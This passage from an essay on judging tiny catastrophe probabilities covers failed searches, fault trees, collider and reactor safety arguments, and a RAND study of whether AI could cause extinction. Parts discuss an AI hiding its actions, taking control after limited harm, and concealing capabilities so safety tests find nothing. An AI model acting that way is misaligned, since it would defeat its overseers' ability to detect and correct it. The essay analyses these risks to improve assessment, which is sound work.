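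Their formula for a negative test result is the same as the one above when there are no false alarms. If searchers have a probability *f* of reporting a route that isn't there, finding nothing multiplies the odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). With *d* at 90% and *f* at 50%, a prior of 5% falls to about 1%, compared with about 0.5% without false alarms.

Hahn and colleagues also discuss "epistemic closure", the extent to which a record can be relied on to include a fact if that fact is true. A railway timetable has almost complete closure, so if the entry for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle doesn't mention Hatfield, you can conclude that the train doesn't stop there. Closure can be much lower when someone organising a staff picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If everyone else has replied, you can expect Smith to come, but if nobody has replied, you have learned nothing. Hahn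 and colleagues gave 72 undergraduates arguments based on a timetable, a library catalogue, a newspaper archive and hospital notes. The type of record affected both how firm the students' conclusions were and how much weight they gave to a missing entry compared with a positive one.

A list of routes to catastrophe may be incomplete, and we don't know how many routes are missing. A train timetable can list every stop because the people who write it decide where the trains stop, but people who list a technology's dangers don't decide what those dangers are.

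We can also be right to dismiss something after a search that could not have found it. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to see. Looking for it has zero detection power, so our failure to see it is no evidence against it. We disbelieve in the teapot because its prior is tiny, and a sceptic could dismiss some catastrophe for the same reason. But that would be Thorstad's argument from priors, and the failed search would add nothing to it.

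### The no alternatives argument

Physicists sometimes trust a theory they can't yet test because nobody has found another that fits the facts. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out when this is reasonable. They prove that failing to find an alternative raises the probability that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, provided five assumptions hold:

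1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one gives us no further information about the theory.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes it harder to find one, and a more difficult problem never makes it easier.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be right.
5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger number makes both the failure and the theory less likely.

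The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

The same reasoning supports safety if we replace "alternatives to the theory" with "routes to catastrophe". Finding no route makes it more likely that there are few routes or none. The philosopher van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question. He sees no reason why a theory should be more likely to be true just because it has fewer rivals, unless we assume that scientists pick theories at random. Even if he is right about physics, his objection doesn't affect the argument about catastrophe. A technology with no route to catastrophe is safe by definition, so the fourth assumption needs no defence.

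Dawid and colleagues themselves raise a different problem, which does apply to a failed search for a mechanism. Scientists may fail to find an alternative because none exists or because the problem is too hard for them, and the failure may support the second explanation more than the first.

Suppose the problem is equally likely to be manageable or too hard. Searchers would find an existing route to catastrophe 90% of the time if it is manageable, and never if it is too hard, so their overall chance of finding an existing route is 45%. After a failed search, a sceptic who thought it 5% likely that a route exists lowers that estimate to 2.8%. A pessimist who started at 90% falls only to 83%, and is now 84% sure that the problem was too hard. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. The pessimist was already confident that a route existed, and so attributes the failure mostly to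 the difficulty of the problem.

The second assumption is also doubtful for new technologies. A complicated system that interacts with many other things may offer more routes to catastrophe and make them harder to find. We need the detection power for cases where a route exists. If those cases mostly involve complicated systems, it will be lower than the searchers' average across all cases.

The argument's strength also depends on the prior probabilities assigned to different numbers of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* recounts Tushar Menon's objection that the argument has a significant effect only if we choose implausible priors. The paper replies that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field. Physicists can defend such priors by pointing to many theories that passed later tests, but people who look for ways a new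 technology could end civilisation have no comparable record to support theirs.

### Missing branches

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people judge whether a list of dangers is complete. They used fault trees, diagrams that engineers draw to set out what could go wrong. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

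People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" an average of 7.8%. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the named branches. Faults from those branches belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have been much higher.

| Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
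| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The middle column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree. The last group's tree left out flat batteries and empty fuel tanks, which most drivers have experienced, yet the group treated the tree as covering 77% of failures when it covered about 39%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing.

If people misjudge detection power in the same way, a failed search will reassure them too much. With a prior of 5%, a failed search seems to leave a 1.2% chance that a route exists if people think its detection power is 77%. If the true figure is 39%, the chance is 3.1%. The comparison is loose because the participants judged someone else's list rather than searching for faults themselves, but most of us do the same when we read an expert's list of possible disasters.

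Later researchers disagreed about the explanation. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found a similar effect among hospitality managers in 1988, and thought it arose because people neglect causes that don't come to mind. In the same year, Edward Hirt and John Castellan suggested that people assign some of the missing faults to the remaining branches. For example, someone with no battery branch might count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. If so, some of the apparent neglect is only a difference in how people sort the faults.

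Related experiments on "unpacking" compare a general description with a more detailed one. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people what share of deaths result from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When other people estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler concluded that spelling out the parts of an event generally makes it seem more probable. But Steven Sloman and colleagues failed to find this in 2004. Naming typical examples made little difference in their experiments, and naming unusual ones lowered the estimates. Listing a danger's strangest forms to show that it is real may therefore make it seem less likely.

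### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an unusually direct search for a mechanism by which AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the work with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

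The team counted only outcomes in which every human died. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

They concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and they would produce less smoke than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. This conclusion rests on things people can count, so the search probably would have found a mechanism if one existed. However, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), a study in the *Lancet* named both nuclear war and malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, while calling both unlikely.

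RAND's team was less sure about disease. They thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. But the team could neither establish that disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

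The third verdict went against the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but the team concluded that someone who deliberately heated the planet much more could leave none. They call this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they add that it isn't clear what AI would contribute.

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but not completely impossible. The team thinks none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep running after its human maintainers were gone. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger, but supports research on AI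 safety.

The sceptics who ran this search partly succeeded, so it is a poor basis for saying that nobody can describe a mechanism. Their hypothesis was also easier to keep than it sounds, because the word "conclusively" meant they could have kept it despite finding any number of worrying but uncertain scenarios.

The better argument for a low risk comes from *q*, since all four requirements have to be met. Suppose each has a 10% chance this century. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000, which is the threshold for near zero. But they are probably not independent, because an AI that could run power stations without people would probably also be good at controlling other physical systems and at persuading people. If the first requirement has a 10% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones are met, the chance of all four is 1.25%. These figures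 are invented, and RAND's team gave no probability. An AI that met all four requirements could still fail.

### Whether the critics should name a route

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, argued that RAND's conclusion was far too confident. It pointed out that the team gave no reason why a future AI would use only nuclear weapons, disease and the climate. In its view, the team had tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

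The Observatory also objected that extinction was the wrong place to start. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. When the Germans bombed Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might similarly take control after doing limited harm. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, because nobody could stop it.

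A reader replied that the Observatory should have begun by naming a strategy that RAND had missed. The reader argued that however clever a rogue AI was, its tools would be limited, and that RAND had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone. The reader also said that taking control wouldn't help an AI kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The reply was that an AI in control of a population could order some people to kill others or to build new weapons under a false pretext.

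The reader's demand for a named route is reasonable if the Observatory wants to show that a particular mechanism works, and naming one would also let other people check it. But a search of three domains has limited detection power, and people can point this out without naming a fourth. RAND's point about how widely people are spread, which the XPT's low forecasters also made, does bear on routes outside those three domains.

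That point is much weaker against an AI already in control, since it would have time to find the survivors. So the Observatory is right that RAND left out an important possibility. But Rotterdam doesn't show how likely that possibility is. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would first have to get into a position where its threats were as credible. And most Dutch people survived the occupation. To get from loss of control to extinction, we still have to assume that the AI would want everyone dead or would not care whether they lived.

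### When the danger can search too

A search is less likely to find a danger that comes from an intelligent adversary. The ways an asteroid or a faulty valve can cause harm don't depend on who examines it. An adversary can use any route it can think of and carry out, so a cleverer one has more routes, and searchers are least likely to find the extra ones. Similarly, a chess player can't list in advance the moves a much stronger opponent will make.

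Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that an AI about as clever as its examiners would have a route to catastrophe. If a search that had a 90% chance of finding any such route finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 0.5%. Now suppose that a more capable AI would have a further 5% chance of finding a route that no human could recognise. The search could not have detected such a route, so that 5% is unchanged and the total is about 5.5%.

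Cleverness also affects *q*. If no human can think of a route to catastrophe, no terrorist will use it, and it can lead to catastrophe only by accident. This is some reassurance about human attackers, but not about an adversary that can find the route itself.

Blocking the routes we find may also help less than we expect. Suppose there are ten routes, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding and closing each one. An accident that happens by a random route has a 10% chance of happening by one they missed. An adversary that knows all ten and can take any of them needs only one to be open, and there is a 65% chance that at least one is, assuming the defenders find each route independently.

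An adversary might also interfere with the search. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) note in *Dark Speculation* that open-ended tests can't fully reveal the risks of an AI system that conceals what it can do. Finding no dangerous ability is then weak evidence that the system lacks one, because a system hiding one would give the same result.

Even a superintelligent adversary could not break the laws of physics, so the energy argument against atmospheric ignition would still hold. But a list of failed attempts to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence of safety when such an adversary is involved.

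### Better searches

One way to improve a search is to hire a red team, a group that plays the adversary and looks for ways around the defences. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would have done better later, or found other harmful uses for such models. They also point out that red teams test only the dangers they anticipate, with the prompts and settings they think of. A red team that gets past the defences has found a real weakness, but failure is reassuring only to the extent that the team was as capable and persistent as the adversary.

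Carpenter and colleagues propose a more systematic approach that they call dark speculation. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They want people to imagine as many of the third group as possible before they happen. They also warn against assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a habit Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

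They model this on an exercise in which the US government gives insurers a detailed story about a terrorist attack that has never occurred, and the insurers have to estimate their losses. In one story, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. In dark speculation, one organisation would write such stories about AI. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate how likely each event was and how much damage it would do. The organisation would publish the results and repeat the process with another story.

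Keeping the two groups apart should stop writers from grading their own stories. The underwriters can also give a dramatic but implausible story a very low probability, so Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive fear as well as complacency. They represent the total loss by time *t* as

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*),

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss. Someone who counts only past events gives a new kind of catastrophe a rate of zero, while the underwriters can give it a rate as soon as somebody has imagined it.

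One weakness is that the stories have to be detailed. Tversky and Kahneman's flood and invasion experiments suggest that a vivid cause can make underwriters' estimates too high. But a correct estimate for one detailed story covers only a small part of the risk, so the total for a few stories could be too low. The underwriters should therefore also estimate the probability of the broader kind of event each story belongs to. Even then, they would have no direct estimate for catastrophes nobody had imagined.

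*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead uses failure-mode analysis, which divides a catastrophe into steps and looks for the barrier that should stop each one. First something goes wrong, then the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and they fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, so a sceptic has to say which barrier would hold and a pessimist has to explain why it would fail. The paper also includes a slower route, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. RAND's study would have missed that outcome because nobody has to die. In the standard version of the method, engineers score how easily they could detect each failure, but Sienicki and Sienicki, who wrote the paper, give no such scores and no probability of extinction.

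These proposals would probably raise detection power, but we would still need to measure it. Two teams could search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 ways an AI system could cause a serious accident, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first did, so its detection power is about 50%. The first team found 10 of the second's 25, so its detection power is about 40%. If the teams work independently, these figures imply about 50 ways in total, of which the teams have found 35, or 70%, and missed about 15. If both teams have the same blind spots, their lists will overlap more and the search will look more complete than it is.

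This comparison doesn't work when both teams find nothing. An organiser could instead plant flaws in a test system and count how many the searchers find, as software engineers sometimes do with deliberate bugs. By the rule of three, a team that finds all of 30 planted flaws has shown only that its detection power is probably above 90%. To show the 99.81% detection power needed to lower a prior of 5% to 1 in 10,000, it would have to find all of about 1,600 planted flaws. Lowering the probability to one in a million would take about 160,000. Because people would have to invent the flaws, even a perfect score would provide no evidence about routes that nobody can imagine.

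## How often arguments for a tiny probability are wrong

People looking for routes to catastrophe can miss one, and people who calculate that a known route is almost impossible can make a mistake. Ord and colleagues worked out how much the possibility of such errors should change the final probability.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

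P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example, that probability is one in a billion, and the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. They suppose that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

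The formula also covers claims that something can't happen. When Bethe called atmospheric ignition "simply impossible", he set P(X | A) to zero, but the second term remains.

If the report is flawed, the true risk could be far higher than its figure of one in a billion, but it can be lower by at most one in a billion. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 different events a one-in-a-million chance, but 100 of them really have a chance of 1 in 100. About one of the 10,000 events will happen, so events that were given a one-in-a-million chance happen about 1 time in 10,000. In *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models*, Judd (2018) likewise argues that model errors often make forecasts understate the chance of improbable events. He suggests that forecasters publish odds that add up to more than 100%, as bookmakers do, with the excess showing how far they distrust their own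 model.

### Theories, models and calculations

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three types. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply a good theory badly, or somebody may slip in the calculation. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation).

In a made-up example, someone who is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the calculation should be about 98.8% sure of the argument, which leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw.

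Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated from the Earth's heat, in the 19th century, that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside.

Ord and colleagues use the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 as their example of an error in a model. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the ingredients of the fuel. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers were leading experts in a hard science and knew that lives were at stake. However, they were wrong only by a factor of between two and four. A safety argument with a margin of a thousand would still hold after an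 error of that size, but it might not after one like Kelvin's, which was a factor of more than a hundred.

Simple mistakes are common too. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply errors in 1–2% of drug doses, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. They think risk analysts are probably more careful, but not thousands of times more careful, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

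Repeated checks can miss even a simple error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how a magnet built for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, exploded during a test in 2007. The director of the laboratory that built the magnet said his staff were "dumbfounded" that they had missed a simple balance of forces, both in the design and in four engineering reviews.

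Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often whole arguments fail. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. A statistical model gave an estimated rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a minimum because a seriously flawed paper may never be retracted.

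This is a rough guide at best. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and more than a third of retractions are for misconduct rather than honest error. A flawed paper can also reach a correct conclusion. The track record of actual safety arguments would be a better guide, and physicists have published a long series of them about colliders.

### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the scare seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm fears that the machine might make a black hole. He called a disaster "not plausible" but mentioned another possibility, the strangelet.

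A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe how a negatively charged strangelet might destroy the Earth. It would attract a positively charged nucleus and might absorb it. If the result was still negative, it would attract another nucleus, and so on until the whole Earth had become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

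Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist then reviewed the danger in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They found that for a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, the collider would have to be able to make such lumps, and the lumps would have to be negatively charged. They gave reasons to doubt each of these four conditions.

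The proposed mechanism for a strangelet disaster had separate steps that people could test, so physicists had better grounds for calling it unlikely than they would have had for a vague fear that the collider might do something terrible. For example, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by a group of physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, reported that the particles produced at RHIC matched simple thermodynamic models, which severely limits how many strangelets such collisions could make.

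The reviewers also relied on the Moon's survival under cosmic rays. Dar and colleagues found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, any strangelet produced flies off at nearly the speed of light and probably breaks up in its next collision. In a collider, the beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might be left almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues thought the assumptions needed for this to matter were unlikely, but accepted that if they held, the Moon's survival would set no useful limit on the risk.

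Dar and colleagues looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae, but astronomers see too few such explosions for this to be common. This gave the limit of 1 in 50 million over ten years, and they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow, because if the risk were at their limit, a run of that length would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

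The supernova argument also had a gap. If strangelets decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second, those in space would vanish before they reached a star, but one made in a laboratory might last long enough to do harm. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined possible flaws of this kind and noted that they didn't affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

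Jaffe and colleagues wrote in the first version of their review that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it, and put more weight on the theoretical arguments. According to Kent, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

### A flaw in the correction

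Jaffe and colleagues had also considered vacuum decay, in which a violent collision tips empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. About 10^47 comparable natural collisions had happened close enough in space and time to affect us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. From these figures, they put the risk below 2 in 10^36.

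In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that nobody could survive vacuum decay to observe it, a problem that Ćirković and colleagues later called the anthropic shadow. They based their argument instead on when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them, but the Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years. Since natural collisions should cause at least a thousand times as many disasters as colliders would, the risk from colliders would be below one in a trillion per year.

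Kent criticized this too, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after it forms, so we can't infer how common such events are from the date when the Earth formed. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom mainly needed the date, because vacuum decay could ruin a region of space before any planets formed there. But Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand. On the most cautious assumptions it could be as low as ten, which would raise the limit to one in 10 billion.

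Ord and colleagues think this episode demonstrated a flaw in an important safety argument, which went unnoticed while RHIC ran for five years. Thomas would disagree because he thinks our survival is ordinary evidence that needs no correction. If he is right, the mistake was in the correction Tegmark and Bostrom published in *Nature*. Either way, competent people published a flawed argument about the end of the world, and others relied on it.

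### Three arguments about black holes

The case for the LHC's safety changed several times. Johnson recounts that in 1999 physicists assured people that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists expect but have never observed in a real black hole. The next year a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned the theory, and CERN commissioned new work.

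Johnson suspects that the physicists were working towards an answer they had already chosen. He quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, calling the reviews a "foregone conclusion". In context, Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter. But all five members of the 2008 review group worked in CERN's theory division, so outsiders had some reason to want a second opinion.

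*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) presents the new case as a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed.

1. Quantum mechanics implies that a tiny black hole should decay almost at once, in something like 10^-27 seconds, because no known law protects it.
2. If it didn't decay, it would usually carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made many charged black holes, which would have slowed down and stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Both are still here.
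3. If it somehow lost its charge without decaying, one made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. The survival of the Earth and the Sun would then prove nothing, so Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast such a black hole would grow.

In the theories that allow these black holes, gravity becomes much stronger than usual below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 billionths of a metre, the black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the solar system's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 billionths of a metre, black holes from cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs (very dense stars) that astronomers know are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies whatever the distance.

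Using several arguments can greatly reduce the chance of error. If each of three arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that would ruin all of them, that chance is at least 1 in 1,000. Kent warned about such shared mistakes for RHIC, where the limits from astronomy relied on some of the same theory as the arguments they were supposed to support.

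The first two black hole arguments may give more assurance together than two independent arguments would, because the second is more likely to hold if the first fails. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process much like the one that makes it evaporate, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are more likely to be wrong about the loss of charge too. If the black hole keeps its charge, the second argument holds. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens.

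Even a good argument of this kind covers only the machine it was written for. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to redo the analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's design energy.

### What is left when an argument fails

Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but didn't think it settled the question. As an example, they set the acceptable limit at 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, then has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

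The weak point in this approach is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. The table shows how much that probability matters when a report gives a risk of one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if a flaw means 1 in 100 | Risk if a flaw means 1 in 1,000 | Risk if a flaw means 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
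| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 900 million |

There are sometimes good reasons to choose the last column. A commenter on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that the theory that led physicists to suggest microscopic black holes also predicts that they evaporate. If that theory is nonsense, the LHC probably can't make black holes at all, so the error would make a disaster less likely. This is a strong reply when the suspected flaw is in the theory, but it doesn't help if the flaw is in the calculations about white dwarfs, since a mistake there would leave black holes just as possible as before.

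In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the essay under which the comment appeared, Alexander (2010) suggests a more general way to think about P(X | not A). He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, we should go back to what we believed without it, which might be 50%. He therefore separates the confidence inside an argument from the confidence we should have after allowing for its possible flaws. Some people online had put the chance of the LHC destroying the world as low as 1 in 10^25, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. Their argument assumed that the two kinds of collision were alike in every relevant way, but Giddings and Mangano found a relevant difference.

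Alexander concludes that an argument we are 99% confident in can lower a probability by a factor of at most 100, however small the number it produces. Such an argument could at best lower a 5% probability to 1 in 2,000, or a probability of 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million.

So the formula limits how much an argument can reassure us, but the possibility of error doesn't by itself imply a danger. For a catastrophe with no known mechanism, P(X | not A) is roughly the prior, so someone who shares Thorstad's very low priors can accept everything Ord and colleagues say and still give a near-zero probability. Someone with a strong general reason for concern would need an extremely reliable argument for safety to do the same.

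Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their own argument might be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that we should then take reports at face value. In their example the probability becomes

0.9 × (one in a billion) + 0.1 × (one in a million),

or about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the reported figure. This is a good answer to general doubts about their method. But it keeps the assumption that a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. If it leaves only one in a million, the risk is about one in 500 million even for someone who has no doubts about the method.

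### When people are a million to one sure

Psychologists have measured how often people are wrong when they claim to be almost certain. In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people questions such as which of two causes of death was more common, and had them give the odds that their answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only about 73% of the time, when they should have been right 99%. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong about one time in ten. Careful instruction in what the odds meant reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. Many participants were willing to bet money on their answers.

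The 1977 participants answered general-knowledge questions from memory, so their error rate doesn't show how often physicists make mistakes in a reviewed calculation. The choice of questions may also have made them look more overconfident. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues found that overconfidence disappeared when they asked people to compare German cities picked at random, instead of using a set of questions that might include many with surprising answers. But their scale stopped at 100%, so it couldn't distinguish odds of a thousand to one from odds of a million to one. The 1977 result is still a good reason to distrust "a million to one" when it rests on a feeling of certainty and no calculation.

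### Reactor estimates and the record

Nuclear engineers calculate accident risks in detail, and there have been enough accidents to check their calculations roughly. For example, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 forecast one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues compared this forecast with the actual record of three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years.

If the study's rate had applied everywhere, we would expect 0.75 core melts in that time, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. That is fairly strong evidence against the estimate, but its strength depends on which core melts we count. The study examined two American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. If we leave Chernobyl out, the chance of two or more is about 17%, which is only weak evidence. If we include Chernobyl and count each of the three reactors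 that melted down at Fukushima separately, there were five core melts, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 1,000. But one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so we can't treat them as independent.

People also disagree about what the record implies for reactors running today. In 2016 the physicist Suvrat Raju argued that the record contradicts the industry's risk analyses, even allowing for differences in safety between periods and regions. Defenders of the industry answer that engineers improved their plants after each accident, so the past rate is too high for today's reactors. The record is stronger evidence against lower claimed rates. If the rate for all the reactors in the record had been 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more core melts would have been about 1 in 2,000. Even excluding Chernobyl, the chance of two or more would have been only about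 1%.

In 1978, a panel reviewing the 1975 study for the US nuclear regulator couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but thought its margins of error were much too narrow. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

On the simplest count, the study was wrong by a factor of about four. That error is far smaller than the thousandfold error in Ord and colleagues' example, or the similar one NASA's managers made about the shuttle before Challenger. This may be partly because the study's estimate, 1 in 20,000 per year, was not extremely small. An unnoticed flaw has to be fairly serious to dominate an estimate of that size, but almost any flaw would dominate an estimate of one in a billion.

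### Lotteries and asteroids

Some tiny probabilities are sound. If a lottery has a billion tickets and one winner, Bob's ticket has a one in a billion chance. The draw might be rigged, but as Alexander notes, we have no more reason to think somebody rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. So P(X | not A), the probability that Bob wins if the argument is wrong, is also about one in a billion, and the possibility of error doesn't change the estimate.

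This works only for errors that affect all the players equally and don't create more winners. Alexander admits that the organisers might declare everybody a winner and split the prize. That is probably more likely than one in a billion, and if so, it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning. A commenter on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* adds that we might have misheard "million" as "billion". Bob's chance is tiny either way, though we may not know it to within a factor of ten.

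Asteroids are a better comparison for other catastrophes, because the tickets argument doesn't apply to them. Kent puts the risk of an impact by an asteroid 10 kilometres across at about one in 100 million per year, ten times the figure that Ord and colleagues cite for large impacts. Even Kent's figure is only about one in a million per century.

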